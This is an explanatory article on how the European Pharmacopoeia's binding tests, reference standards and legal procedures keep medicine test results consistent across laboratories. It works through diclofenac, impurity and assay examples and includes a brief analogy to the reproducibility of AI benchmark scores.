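# The European Pharmacopoeia's shared tests and reference standards, and whether AI testing could have an equivalent

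## What a pharmacopoeia is and why laboratories need one

A pharmacopoeia is an official collection of quality standards for medicines and their ingredients. For each one, it sets out the tests a sample must pass, how to carry them out and which results count as a pass. The United States, Japan and India each have their own, while many countries share the European Pharmacopoeia (Ph. Eur.). It is based on a 1964 Council of Europe convention, and the Council's European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM) in Strasbourg runs it. According to EDQM's *The European Pharmacopoeia*, the standards bind every producer who wants to sell medicines in the 39 states that have ratified the convention. EDQM also supplies small amounts of well-characterised material, which laboratories test alongside their own samples.

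Shared tests and reference standards exist because two laboratories can test the same medicine and get different results. Suppose a batch of tablets must contain at least 95.0% of the active substance promised on the label. The manufacturer's laboratory finds 95.4%, and the batch goes on sale. In another country, an official medicines control laboratory (OMCL), a public laboratory that tests medicines for the authorities independently of manufacturers, runs the test on a box from the market and finds 94.7%. These figures are invented but realistic, and both laboratories may have worked carefully. No patient would notice the difference, but the first result is a pass and the second is a fail, so the medicines authority has to decide whether the rest of the batch may stay on sale.

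The authority has to treat 94.7% as a failure, however near the limit it is. The Ph. Eur. opens with General Notices, the rules for reading everything else in it, and *European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards* (Lodi, 2016) reproduces the relevant one. The limits already allow for normal analytical error, acceptable variation in manufacture and some deterioration, and nobody may add a further tolerance when judging a result. The rule is strict because, if each laboratory could set its own margin for error, 39 countries would soon be applying different limits. But it makes the decision depend heavily on a single number and on the laboratory that produced it.

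### Why two careful laboratories disagree

Measurement scientists distinguish two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory tests the same sample repeatedly over a short time, with the same method, equipment and operator. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the same sample. Reproducibility is nearly always worse, because every laboratory has small faults and habits, such as a balance that reads slightly heavy or a slightly different way of shaking the flask, that push all of its results in the same direction.

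A short formula connects the two. Write s_r for the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory, s_L for the standard deviation of the offsets between laboratories, and s_R for the total spread of single results from different laboratories. Provided that a laboratory's offset has nothing to do with the scatter of its repeats,

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

If s_r is 0.3 percentage points and s_L is 0.4 for the tablets, then s_R² is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and s_R is 0.5. The difference between single results from two laboratories then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7, the same as the gap between 95.4 and 94.7. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one pair of laboratories in three would differ by more than that.

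Repeating the test in the same laboratory has limited benefit, because averaging n results divides s_r² by n but leaves s_L² unchanged. With four repeats, the standard deviation of the laboratory's average falls from 0.5 to 0.43. With a hundred it falls to 0.40, and further repeats barely reduce it. The average of a hundred repeats looks precise to 0.03 points but can still be half a point from the true value, because the repeats all share the laboratory's offset and so cannot reveal it.

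Averaging one test from each of four laboratories would be far more reliable than averaging four tests from one laboratory, and the standard deviation of that average is 0.25. Suppose a batch's true content is 95.5%, which is within the legal limit. A single test in a randomly chosen laboratory would fail it about 16% of the time, the average of a hundred tests in that laboratory about 11% of the time, and the average of one test from each of four laboratories only about 2% of the time. But no authority can send every batch to four laboratories. In 2023, according to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, OMCLs evaluated around 11,900 final batches of human vaccines and blood-derived medicines alone. It is more practical to reduce s_L, so that one laboratory's result can stand in for another's.

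### A written method, a common material and a competent laboratory

Laboratories get different results partly because they carry out the same named test in different ways. For instance, the amount of drug a tablet releases in half an hour depends on how fast the apparatus stirs, so a limit on drug release means little unless the method specifies the stirring speed. The Ph. Eur. gives its written instructions in monographs, each of which is the official text for one substance or product and sets out the tests it must pass, the methods and the limits. When many monographs need the same technique, a general chapter describes it once for all of them. The limits are based on data from normal analytical practice, so a limit may no longer be suitable if a laboratory changes the method.

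Two laboratories can follow the same instructions exactly and still get different results because their instruments differ, so the pharmacopoeia has reference standards as well as written methods. A reference standard is a characterised batch of material, or a spectrum, that the European Pharmacopoeia Commission has adopted for a stated use in official tests. EDQM's *Purpose and Use* lists chemical reference substances (CRS), biological reference preparations (BRP), herbal reference standards (HRS) and reference spectra. One use is in an assay, a test of how much active substance or biological activity a sample contains. The laboratory measures the reference standard and the sample on the same instrument, divides the sample's reading by the standard's, and multiplies the result by the content officially assigned to the standard. If the detector reads 2% high, it does so for both, and the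 error cancels out. Comparing the sample with the standard doesn't correct or reveal errors that affect only the sample, such as the operator failing to get all of the drug out of a crushed tablet.

Most reference standards have simpler uses than this. In Lodi's breakdown of the collection, 45% were used for identification, which means checking that a substance matches its label, and only 17% for assays. The rest helped analysts find or measure impurities, or check that the equipment could tell one component from another. A reference standard is officially valid only for the uses that the Ph. Eur. prescribes. EDQM does not guarantee it for other uses, which are the user's own responsibility.

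Test results for many biological medicines have meaning only in comparison with a shared reference material. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* (Coxon, Longstaff and Burns, 2019) points out that a milligram of an enzyme from one manufacturer need not have the same activity as a milligram from another, so weight is a poor measure of activity. Emil von Behring faced this problem in Berlin in the 1890s, when his horse serum against diphtheria worked but varied greatly in strength from batch to batch. Paul Ehrlich, who worked with him, concluded that the only accurate way to state a batch's strength was to compare it with one chosen serum, the standard. Biological units are still defined by comparison with a standard. Each unit is arbitrary and has no physical existence apart from the material that defines it.

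A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons links it to a reference. Coxon and colleagues use the example of a 30 cm ruler. Its maker checks it against a factory standard, which is linked through other standards to the international definition of the metre, so rulers from different factories agree. A medicines manufacturer does much the same when it calibrates a cheaper in-house standard against the official one and uses the in-house standard from day to day. Lodi notes that European manufacturing rules allow this once the manufacturer has demonstrated and documented the link. The chain for a biological unit ends with the material in a vial, rather than with a property of light as the ruler's does. Laboratories can still agree with one another, as the tablet dispute requires, if their chains all end with the same material.

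Good methods and materials are of little use to a laboratory that handles them badly, so OMCLs work under a shared quality system built on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. They audit one another and take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares the results. EDQM ran ten such studies in 2023, five physico-chemical and five biological. *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use* (Milne, 2025) shows how this work helps countries avoid repeating each other's tests. For vaccines and blood products, a member state of the European Union may require an official laboratory to test each batch before sale, but it must accept the result if another member state's laboratory has already tested that batch. Milne summarises this as one batch, one testing, one certificate.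 A country can sensibly agree to this only if it trusts other countries' laboratories to produce accurate results.

The manufacturer and the OMCL in the example may still disagree, and the General Notices determine which evidence counts if they do. Manufacturers may use other methods for routine control if the authority agrees and the methods lead to the same verdict. In case of doubt or dispute, however, only the Ph. Eur. procedures are authoritative, and in arbitration only the official reference standards are. A manufacturer whose 95.4% came from a quick in-house method and a commercial calibrator would have to repeat the test with the official method and reference standard. If both sides have already used these, the rule cannot resolve their disagreement, and the remaining difference between their results is the part of s_L that the pharmacopoeia has failed to remove.

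### Who does the work, and how much of it there is

The European Pharmacopoeia Commission, set up under the convention, adopts both the texts and the reference standards. Outside experts draft the texts. There were 955 of them in 2023, all volunteers, from authorities, OMCLs, universities and the pharmaceutical industry. EDQM organises this work, characterises and ships the reference standards, and acts as secretariat to the OMCL network. It has more than 400 staff (Depraetere, 2025, *Regulatory Perspectives for Driving Sustainability*), though some work on other matters, such as blood transfusion and cosmetics. Manufacturers test their own products, and OMCLs check a selection of them.

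In December 2025, the Ph. Eur. had 39 states and the European Union as members, and 33 observers. EDQM's *Reference standards*, from its 2023 annual report, reports a collection of 3,171 items. EDQM constantly replaces batches as they run out, and in January 2026 alone it released 3 new reference standards and 17 replacement batches (EDQM, 2026). EDQM counts 130 countries that apply Ph. Eur. texts, and in 2023 it sent reference standards directly to 135 countries. These figures measure use, and most of the countries counted have no treaty obligation to follow the texts. The OMCL network had 69 laboratories in 43 countries in July 2025, according to the Egyptian Drug Authority (2025), which had just joined it.

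In 2023, a European programme that tests medicines authorised jointly by several countries completed about 1,300 product testing projects. In 3.4% of them, about 44, an official laboratory reported at least one result outside the specification. A manufacturer should release a batch only after its own tests have come out within the limits, so many of these results probably contradicted the manufacturer's, as happened with the tablets, although a medicine can also deteriorate between the two tests. The percentage can't be applied to medicines in general, because laboratories commonly choose what to test by risk, as EDQM's *OMCL* page on the network's mission explains.

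### The same problem in testing AI models

People who test AI models also produce numbers that others would like to rely on. An evaluator, who may work for the developer, a government institute or a university, usually starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or faulty programs to repair. Running a model on a benchmark requires a harness, the software that supplies the prompts, gives the model its tools, handles its memory, limits its time or spending and passes its answers on for marking. A scorer then marks each answer, perhaps by comparing it with a stored solution, running the repaired program to see if it works, or using another AI model to judge it. The result is a score, often the percentage of tasks solved. Many models answer differently when given the same prompt twice. This variation corresponds to s_r, and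 an evaluator can average it out by running the benchmark more often. Two evaluators with different harnesses may still get different scores from the same model on the same tasks, and, as with the tablets, more runs by either of them will not remove that difference. Medicines laboratories reduce the differences between their results with a common written method, a common material and checks on one another's competence. Could shared methods and materials do the same for evaluators of AI models?

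## How a European Pharmacopoeia text is written and made binding

The European Pharmacopoeia's shared tests for medicines have legal force in 39 countries under a treaty and, in most of those countries, under EU legislation as well. Medicines laboratories therefore have less choice in how they test than AI evaluators, who usually don't have to run a published benchmark the same way as its publisher.

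### The treaty

Eight governments signed the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Elaboration of a European Pharmacopoeia* (1964): Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Under Article 1, the parties must gradually write a common pharmacopoeia, and each must make the pharmacopoeia's monographs the official standards in its own country. This obligation falls on states rather than companies. France must give the monographs official status because it has ratified the convention, and a tablet manufacturer in Lyon must meet them because French and EU law require it.

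Article 6 gives the work to the European Pharmacopoeia Commission, which sets the general principles, decides on methods of analysis, arranges for experts to prepare monographs, and adopts them. Each country sends a delegation of up to three people and must choose them for their competence in the subject. The Commission meets in private.

Each national delegation has one vote. Under Article 7, a decision on a technical matter passes only if no delegation votes against it and a majority of those entitled to sit vote in favour. A delegation that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain. With 39 states, a monograph could pass with 20 votes in favour and 19 delegations absent or abstaining, but one vote against would block it even if the other 38 were in favour.

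Other decisions need three quarters of the votes cast. On these, the EU's delegation votes in place of its member states and has 27 votes, one for each of them. That is 69% of the total when all 39 countries are represented, so the EU could reach three quarters alone only if at least three of the other 12 countries did not vote. The EU has no vote of its own on technical matters, where any single country, inside or outside the EU, can block a text.

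Article 4 places the Public Health Committee, which also consists of national delegations, above the Commission. The committee receives a report on each of the Commission's sessions and must approve any decision that is neither technical nor procedural. It cannot veto a technical decision such as an impurity limit, but it sets the date by which every country must apply the limit, after considering the Commission's recommendation. Without a common date, if France applied a stricter limit from January and Italy from June, the same batch could fail in France and pass in Italy for five months.

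### What EU law adds

EU law applies the pharmacopoeia directly to companies' applications to sell medicines. An applicant must give the authority a dossier on the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. An annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets out the current requirements for this dossier. A paper on the pharmacopoeia by EMA, the EU's medicines agency, quotes the passage that applies all monographs and general chapters to the quality part of the dossier.

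The EU has replaced this directive as part of its largest reform of medicines law in two decades. The Council adopted its position on 28 September 2026 and Parliament completed the procedure on 25 November, according to *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Official Journal published the new laws on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. Until then, the existing rules under the 2001 directive continue, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox.

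The reform changes very little for the pharmacopoeia. The negotiators' final compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), repeats the old annex almost word for word. Ph. Eur. monographs "shall be applicable to all substances, preparations and pharmaceutical forms appearing in it". If a substance has no Ph. Eur. monograph, a member state may require companies to follow its national pharmacopoeia. If neither has a monograph, the authority can accept one from a country outside the EU. Applicants must also use the Ph. Eur.'s chemical and biological reference material where relevant, so the legal obligation covers physical materials as well as written methods.

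Under the same annex, the active substance in a finished medicine may differ from the intended amount by at most 5% at the time of manufacture, unless the company can justify a larger deviation. This default matches the tablet example.

A manufacturer sometimes has to do more than meet the monograph. If it finds a cheaper way to make a drug, and the new process leaves an impurity that the monograph's tests weren't designed to find, it must declare the impurity, state a maximum and describe a suitable test. If the authority thinks that a monograph is too weak to ensure the substance's quality, it may ask the company for a better specification. The authority must then inform the body responsible for the pharmacopoeia, and the company must give that body the details. A weakness that an authority finds in one dossier can therefore lead to a revised monograph that applies to every manufacturer.

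### From a proposal to a vote

New texts start as entries on the Commission's work programme, the list of monographs and chapters it has agreed to prepare or revise. EDQM reports that the Commission added 43 texts in 2023. Users can also make proposals, and EDQM's *General Chapters and Monographs* explains how to submit a draft monograph or ask for a revision.

The monograph on cannabis flower, for example, went through the whole procedure. Patients in some countries inhale or swallow the flower as a medicine, and manufacturers use it to make extracts. As interest in these uses grew, the Commission added the plant to its work programme and assigned the monograph to Group of Experts 13B. Because national rules on cannabis varied widely, the group asked several authorities how their countries used the flower and what quality they required.

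Drafting also involves laboratory work. A group normally starts from existing specifications and manufacturers' data on real batches, and laboratories then test the proposed methods on samples to find out whether they work outside the laboratory that devised them. Official procedures have already been *validated*, or shown to be fit for their purpose. As *New Ph. Eur. Chapter on Implementation of Pharmacopoeial Procedures* (2022) explains, a laboratory that adopts one doesn't normally have to validate it again, though it must assess whether its own conditions could affect the results.

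The draft then goes to public consultation in Pharmeuropa, EDQM's online platform for comments. EDQM's *New general text on comparability of alternative analytical procedures* (2022) announced the consultation on general chapter 5.27, which covers alternative methods, on 13 April. *How to Demonstrate Comparability of Analytical Procedures* gives 30 June as the deadline, so users had about eleven weeks. A company whose product would fail a proposed limit has a strong reason to read the draft closely. For some drafts, it can order a sample and try the method before commenting.

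The experts revise the draft in light of the comments, and the Commission votes on it. It adopted both the cannabis monograph and chapter 5.27 in June 2023, nearly a year after comments on the chapter had closed. In all of 2023, according to EDQM, it adopted 32 new monographs, 5 new general chapters and 192 revised texts, so more than four fifths of the texts it adopted were updates to existing standards.

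EDQM's *Congratulations to appointed Experts and Chairs* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people were appointed for 2025–2028. Some work in industry and so help write standards that their own employers must meet. They have data and practical experience that authorities often lack, but they may also prefer lenient limits. Competitors and official laboratories can object to such limits during the consultation, and only the national delegations can adopt them.

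### Publication and the common date

The cannabis monograph appeared in Supplement 11.5 in January 2024 and applied from 1 July 2024, about a year after the vote. A new edition of the Ph. Eur. then came out every three years, with eight supplements in between. The 12th Edition ended both the printed version and this cycle. According to *European Pharmacopoeia: New Online-only Platform*, each edition now lasts a year and has three issues, one for each of the Commission's three sessions a year.

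The interval between a text's publication and its entry into force has also grown from six months to nine, starting with Issue 13.1 (EDQM, *Ph. Eur. publication schedule evolves to better meet users' needs*, 2025). That issue came out in April 2026, and its new and revised texts come into force on 1 January 2027. A text that takes about seven months from adoption to publication, as the cannabis monograph did, will now apply about sixteen months after adoption.

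Corrections follow a much shorter timetable. Users must apply them as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the month after publication. The European Pharmacopoeia's *New content, Issue 13.2* lists 7 new texts and 44 revised ones with a deadline of 1 April 2027, and 8 corrected texts with a deadline of 31 August 2026. Four monographs, three of them on forms of ephedrine, will also be removed on 1 April 2027. The online platform labels a new or revised text "not yet in force" until its implementation date, and small triangles mark changed passages.

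Manufacturers may need the nine months to prepare because a few revised pages can affect a great many products. Issue 13.1, for example, revised the monographs on purified water and water for injections, which manufacturers use throughout the production of sterile medicines. According to Hornbeck (2026), in *European Pharmacopoeia Issue 13.1 published with new and revised texts*, manufacturers must review the affected specifications, methods and supporting documents before the new texts apply. A revised test may also require new equipment or training.

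### Using a different method

Even though the text is binding, the General Notices allow a manufacturer to use a method other than the official one, such as a faster method for testing hundreds of batches a year. The result must leave no doubt about whether the product would pass the official test, and the medicines authority must agree, because EDQM does not approve alternative methods itself. If there is a dispute, the official method decides it.

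Chapter 5.27 gives guidance on showing that two methods are comparable and adds no new obligations. *New Ph. Eur. Chapter Comparability of Alternative Analytical Procedures* describes the chapter's two parts, a list of prerequisites followed by the comparison. Before making the comparison, the user must have evidence that the alternative procedure meets its own performance criteria.

A common statistical tool for such a comparison is an equivalence test. Suppose the tablet manufacturer measures ten batches with both methods. Its quick method reads 0.3 percentage points higher on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference is then

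0.3 ± 1.83 × 0.5/√10, or about 0.0 to 0.6 points.

If the company decided beforehand to accept an average difference of up to 1.0 point, the quick method passes because the whole interval lies within that margin. A conventional significance test would be less suitable because it is designed to detect a difference, and a few noisy measurements may not show one even when the methods disagree badly.

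Even if the two methods agree on average, they can disagree on whether a particular batch passes. With these invented figures, a batch that contains 94.8% by the official method would typically read 95.1% by the quick one, and the manufacturer would release a batch that should fail. It could guard against this with a stricter internal limit, such as 96.0%. A batch that barely met this limit would fail the official test only if the quick method read more than one percentage point too high, which would happen about 8% of the time if the differences followed a normal distribution. The manufacturer could run the official test on such borderline batches.

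The manufacturer also has to keep the two methods comparable for as long as it uses the alternative. When the Commission revises the official procedure, a comparison with the old version may no longer be valid, so the manufacturer still has to follow each new issue of the Pharmacopoeia.

Some people in industry think that having to get the authority's prior agreement is an unnecessary burden. A series on compliance in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Regulatory Sourcebook* (2020) said that, in its contributors' experience, no other pharmacopoeia or regulatory agency required it. If that is right, a company selling worldwide may be able to change a method quickly elsewhere but have to wait in Europe. The requirement does let European authorities examine the evidence before the company uses the method to release any batches, rather than after a disputed result.

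### Certificates of suitability

A manufacturer of an active substance may supply dozens of medicines companies, each of which must show authorities that the substance meets its monograph. A certificate of suitability saves them from repeating the work. The manufacturer sends its evidence to EDQM, which assesses whether the monograph can adequately control the quality of the substance made by the manufacturer's process. If it can, EDQM issues a certificate, which a medicines company includes in its dossier. Under both the current directive and the Council of the EU's compromise text, the certificate replaces the corresponding data. The manufacturer must also assure the medicines company in writing that it hasn't changed the process since EDQM granted the certificate.

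Excipients, the inactive ingredients of a medicine, can have certificates too. For materials from cattle and other ruminants, a certificate is also the preferred way to show that the manufacturer has controlled the risk of diseases such as BSE. Several authorities outside the EU accept certificates, so one assessment can support applications in many countries. A certificate covers an ingredient and how a factory makes it, but it doesn't show that every later batch passes, so someone still has to test them. The factory may use its own methods if it has shown that they are equivalent to the official ones, but EDQM does not attach them to the certificate when the monograph's methods are adequate.

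### Is the procedure too slow?

Chapter 5.27 took 21 months to get from consultation to publication. A binding text that moved at the same speed would now need another nine months to come into force, or two and a half years in total, not counting the time experts spent on the first draft. Larger changes take longer. In June 2021, the Commission committed to removing the rabbit pyrogen test within five years. In this test, a laboratory injects a product into rabbits and checks whether their temperature rises. The change affected 59 texts, on products from vaccines to containers. EDQM put them out for consultation in January 2023 and planned to take them to the Commission in 2024.

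The Commission's output for 2023 suggests that the unanimity rule rarely blocks routine work. The Commission adopted 229 texts in three sessions, and a single vote against any of them would have stopped it. This figure doesn't show how many drafts never reached a vote, or how many limits the experts relaxed to satisfy one delegation. Outsiders would have difficulty finding out, because the Commission meets in private.

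There is also a good argument for the rule, because the Commission has no inspectors and depends on national authorities to apply its texts. Unanimity means no government has to enforce a technical standard its own delegation voted against. Under majority voting, an outvoted country might apply a text half-heartedly, or even leave the convention, which requires only six months' notice. A faster vote would be little use if the 39 countries then went back to applying different tests.

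The nine-month wait after publication is easier to defend, because industry needs time to adapt and EDQM lengthened the wait for that reason. If a new text applied immediately, a manufacturer with a good product might have to stop releasing batches until it could run the new test. That doesn't justify the year between the end of a consultation and the vote. And when a revision tightens a limit, the wait after publication means that batches that would fail the new test can still lawfully go on sale.

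Changes can sometimes take effect before the common date. The Commission can speed up a revision when patients are in danger, an authority can demand a stricter specification for a particular substance, and a manufacturer can start using a better method once the authority agrees. The last two work case by case, so two manufacturers of the same drug may have to meet different specifications until the revised monograph applies to both.

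## How a laboratory tests a medicine against a monograph

A laboratory that tests a substance against its monograph checks that it has the right substance, looks for impurities and measures the content. It uses reference standards differently at each step. The monograph on diclofenac sodium, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, has most of the usual sections. Rose (2018) used it in *Specific monographs* to train people who work with the Ph. Eur.

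The monograph opens with a definition, which names the compound and limits its content to between 99.0% and 101.0%, calculated for the dried substance. The powder absorbs a little water from the air, so a sample could otherwise fail because someone had left the jar open on a damp day. The upper limit is above 100% because a measurement can come out too high, even though no sample can be more than 100% pure.

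The monograph then describes the substance as a white or slightly yellowish crystalline powder that dissolves freely in methanol. This description is only for information, so a sample can't fail on it. Drafters must still avoid the word "white" on its own, according to EDQM's *Technical guide for the elaboration of monographs* (2022). Very few pharmaceutical materials look truly white next to a white standard, and some buyers have insisted on that comparison in their contracts.

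### Identification

The main identification test for diclofenac sodium uses infrared light. Chemical bonds absorb particular wavelengths, and the analyst compares the sample's absorption spectrum with that of diclofenac sodium CRS. A simple chemical test then confirms that the substance is the sodium salt. EDQM prefers a physical reference standard to a published spectrum unless the material is, for example, too toxic or unstable to supply. A physical standard lets the laboratory record both spectra on its own instrument.

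Pharmacies that prepare medicines themselves may use a second, cheaper set of tests, if national rules allow it and they can trace the substance to a batch certified against the whole monograph. In one of these tests, a solvent carries spots of dissolved diclofenac up a coated plate. The pharmacist also runs a mixture of diclofenac and another drug, indometacin, which must separate into two spots. If the spots run together, the plate can't distinguish the two drugs and the result is invalid. This is a simple system suitability test, a check that the measuring set-up can detect what it is meant to detect.

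Some molecules need a more elaborate comparison. EDQM's *Purposes and Uses of European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards* uses goserelin, a synthetic hormone for treating prostate and breast cancer, as its example for identification. The laboratory can identify goserelin by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). In a strong magnetic field, the molecule's hydrogen atoms absorb radio waves at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them. The analyst dissolves the sample and the reference standard, goserelin for NMR identification CRS, in the same buffer, both at 13 mg per mL, and records both spectra at 25 °C. The spectra must look alike across the whole prescribed range. Because the analyst compares shapes rather than amounts, the standard doesn't need an exact content value. The laboratory must also carry out a second identification test.

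Identification tests only need to distinguish a substance from similar ones on the market. EDQM doesn't want them to be too sensitive, because small amounts of permitted impurities could then make the right substance fail. A batch can therefore pass identification and still contain too many impurities.

### Finding and measuring impurities

Most tests for organic impurities use liquid chromatography. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a column, which is a tube packed with fine particles. The sample's components come out at different times because some cling to the particles more than others. A detector records each component as a peak on a chart called a chromatogram, and the area of the peak shows how much of that component the sample contains.

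The analyst must know which peak belongs to which compound. Buserelin, another synthetic hormone, can contain impurity A, the same molecule with one amino acid, histidine, in its mirror-image form. The laboratory dissolves a vial of this impurity, which EDQM supplies as D-His-buserelin CRS, and mixes the solution with an equal volume of the sample solution. The chromatogram of the mixture has a large peak for each compound, so the analyst knows where the impurity's much smaller peak would appear in the chromatogram of the sample alone. Peaks shift between instruments, partly because the volume of liquid between the pump's mixing chamber and the column varies, so a time printed in the monograph would be less reliable.

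Two compounds can also leave the column so close together that they form a single peak, and the analyst would then miss an impurity. The European Pharmacopoeia's *Chromatographic separation techniques* allows for this in its definition of a peak. Column packings vary between brands and sometimes between batches of one brand, so a laboratory can follow the written method and still get a poor separation.

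Risperidone for system suitability CRS reveals this problem in tests of risperidone, an antipsychotic. The peak of impurity D lies next to the drug's own peak. The analyst checks that the chromatogram looks like the one supplied with the standard, and then calculates

peak-to-valley ratio = H_p / H_v

where H_p is the height of the impurity's peak above the baseline and H_v is the height of the lowest point between the two peaks. The ratio must be at least 1.5. If the impurity's peak is 30 mm high and the curve drops to 10 mm beside it, to take invented figures, the ratio is 3 and the test can go ahead. If the curve drops only to 24 mm on a worn column, the ratio is 1.25, and the laboratory must improve the separation before it can use any results. A pass doesn't show that the sample is pure. It shows that the laboratory could have seen impurity D if the sample contained it.

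To measure an impurity, the laboratory usually compares the impurity's peak with the drug's peak at a known dilution. In the buserelin test, the analyst dilutes the sample solution a hundredfold, so that the drug's peak represents 1%. The comparison assumes that the detector responds equally to both compounds. If an impurity absorbs half as much ultraviolet light as the same weight of drug, the laboratory has to multiply the result by a correction factor of 2, so an apparent 0.08% becomes 0.16%. EDQM leaves out factors between 0.8 and 1.25. For factors below 0.2 or above 5, it recommends comparing the peak with that of a known amount of the impurity itself. Rifamycin B CRS is a standard for this kind of comparison, used to measure rifamycin B as an impurity in the antibiotic rifamycin sodium.

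Most monographs in current use require the analyst to calculate the impurity's percentage, but EDQM notes that in older ones the analyst only checks whether the impurity's peak is larger than a reference peak. Monographs usually set separate limits for each specified impurity, for any other single impurity and for the total.

Peaks below a threshold, 0.05% in EDQM's examples, don't count towards the total. Without this threshold, a laboratory with a sensitive detector would report a total of 0.4% for a batch with ten impurities at 0.04% each, while a laboratory with a poor detector might report zero. The detector also has to produce a signal at least ten times the background noise for a peak at the threshold.

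### Measuring the content

The assay for diclofenac sodium needs no reference standard. The analyst dissolves 0.250 g of the sample in acetic acid and titrates it, adding perchloric acid of known strength until the reaction is complete. Each millilitre of perchloric acid corresponds to 31.81 mg of diclofenac sodium, so a pure, dry sample needs 7.86 mL, and the limits of 99.0% and 101.0% correspond to 7.78 and 7.94 mL. The titration is precise but not specific, since any impurity that reacts with the perchloric acid counts as drug. EDQM accepts such an assay if the identification and impurity tests are specific enough to compensate.

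Many other assays use liquid chromatography and a reference standard with an assigned value. EDQM's example is raltegravir potassium, an HIV medicine. The laboratory uses much the same set-up as for the impurities, but compares the sample's main peak with that of raltegravir potassium CRS. It must also repeat the system suitability test for separation, even if the monograph mentions the test only under impurities. EDQM clarified this in December 2024 after questions from users, according to *EDQM publishes new FAQ on System Suitability Test (SST)*.

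If the analyst makes up both solutions to the same volume, the calculation is

content = (sample area / reference area) × (reference mass / sample mass) × assigned value

In an invented example, the analyst weighs 50.3 mg of the sample and 50.0 mg of the reference standard. The masses needn't match, because the analyst may take up to 10% more or less than the stated quantity as long as the calculation uses the exact amount, as EDQM explains. The peak areas are 10,020 for the sample and 10,000 for the standard, and the standard's assigned value, based on tests in several laboratories, is 99.2%. The content is then

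(10,020 / 10,000) × (50.0 / 50.3) × 99.2% = 98.8%

The sample's peak is 0.2% larger than the standard's, but the analyst weighed out 0.6% more sample than standard. Gram for gram, the sample therefore contains about 0.4% less of the drug.

Suppose a second laboratory gets the same masses and areas but wrongly assumes the reference standard is 100% pure. It reports 99.6%. If the lower limit is 99.0% (also an invented figure) and applies to the substance as weighed, the first laboratory fails the batch and the second passes it. Repeat tests in the second laboratory would also be about 0.8 points too high. The two laboratories need to use the same reference standard and the same assigned value for it.

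They also have to calculate the content on the same basis. If the sample contained 0.5% water and the limit applied to the anhydrous substance, the first laboratory would divide 98.8% by 0.995 and get 99.3%, which is a pass.

For some antimicrobial medicines, a laboratory instead measures the effect on living cells. To find the potency of the antifungal amphotericin B, it compares how strongly the sample and the reference standard, amphotericin B for microbiological assay CRS, inhibit the growth of baker's yeast.

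### Why a laboratory may not add its own tolerance

The batch fails at 98.8% because the 99.0% limit already includes an allowance for normal analytical error, and the General Notices forbid any further tolerance. The batch may well contain 99.0% or more. EDQM estimates the uncertainty in making up a solution of 50 mg in 50 mL at 0.43%, assuming an uncertainty of 0.2 mg in the weighing. The assay needs two such solutions, so their combined uncertainty is √2 × 0.43%, or about 0.6%, which is larger than the 0.2-point shortfall.

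Rose gives an example of how the limits include that allowance. If a chromatographic assay has limits of 96.0% and 102.0%, the 2 points above 100% cover variability in the assay. The 4 points below 100% cover the same variability plus up to 2.0% of impurities. A laboratory that accepted a result of 94.0% because its assay might be off by 2 points would be counting that variability twice.

EDQM bases the limits for a titration on the method's performance. Limits of 99.0% and 101.0% are suitable if repeated results have a relative standard deviation of no more than 0.33% and the method is accurate to within 0.67%. These figures add up to the 1 percentage point allowed on each side of 100%. A less precise titration needs limits of 98.5% and 101.5%, or 98.0% and 102.0%. If the titration can't meet the requirements for these wider limits either, the experts have to choose another kind of assay.

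Experts also use data from real batches, which reflect both measurement error and differences between batches. For water content, they may take the average of at least ten results and add three standard deviations. In one of EDQM's examples, ten batches contained between 3.2% and 5.4% water, and this calculation gave a limit of 6.1%. Experts don't always use the calculated limit. In another example, 52 of 57 batches contained about 0.05% of an impurity or less, and the highest level was 0.09%. The calculation gave 0.11%, but the limit was 0.10%, because impurity limits should stay close to the levels in approved medicines.

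The allowance is only adequate if laboratories keep their errors small, so chromatographic assays have a repeatability requirement. For an assay with an upper limit of 102.0%, repeated injections of the reference solution may have a relative standard deviation of at most 0.41% with three injections, or 0.85% with six. More scatter is acceptable with six because averaging more results reduces its effect. At either maximum, the 90% confidence interval for the average extends about 0.7% on each side. This is roughly a third of the 2% allowance, which leaves room for errors in weighing and dilution.

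Two laboratories with the same result can reach different verdicts against a fixed limit if they round differently. A result of 98.96%, for example, meets a limit of 99.0% only if the laboratory rounds it to one decimal place. Pharmeuropa (2021) listed a clarification of the rounding rule among the changes to the General Notices.

To reduce the risk that a good batch fails through measurement error, a manufacturer can aim for a content well inside the limits.

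### The list of known impurities

A monograph on an organic chemical has a list of impurities near the end, which gives each one a letter, a chemical structure and a name. The list includes the impurities that have their own limits, and may include others that the tests can detect but that don't normally occur above a set level in current production.

Rose points out that the list of impurities may be incomplete. Experts base it on the manufacturing processes they know about, using manufacturers' data and samples. A laboratory could therefore run every test correctly and still miss an impurity from a different process.

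### Checking the equipment

A system suitability test shows whether a particular method is working when the laboratory uses it. Laboratories also need to check the instruments they use for many different medicines, a process called equipment qualification. EDQM supplies sodium aminosalicylate dihydrate, a tuberculosis drug, for this purpose. Its crystals contain about 171 mg of water per gram, by calculation. The laboratory measures the water three times and compares the average with the published range for the measurement method it used.

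| Method | What the laboratory measures | Acceptable average, mg per g |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on drying | Weight lost when the sample dries | 167.2 to 172.0 |
| Semi-micro determination of water | Volume of a reagent that reacts with water | 165.4 to 177.8 |
| Micro determination of water, with the sample introduced as a liquid | Electric charge needed to produce the reagent | 167.3 to 173.7 |

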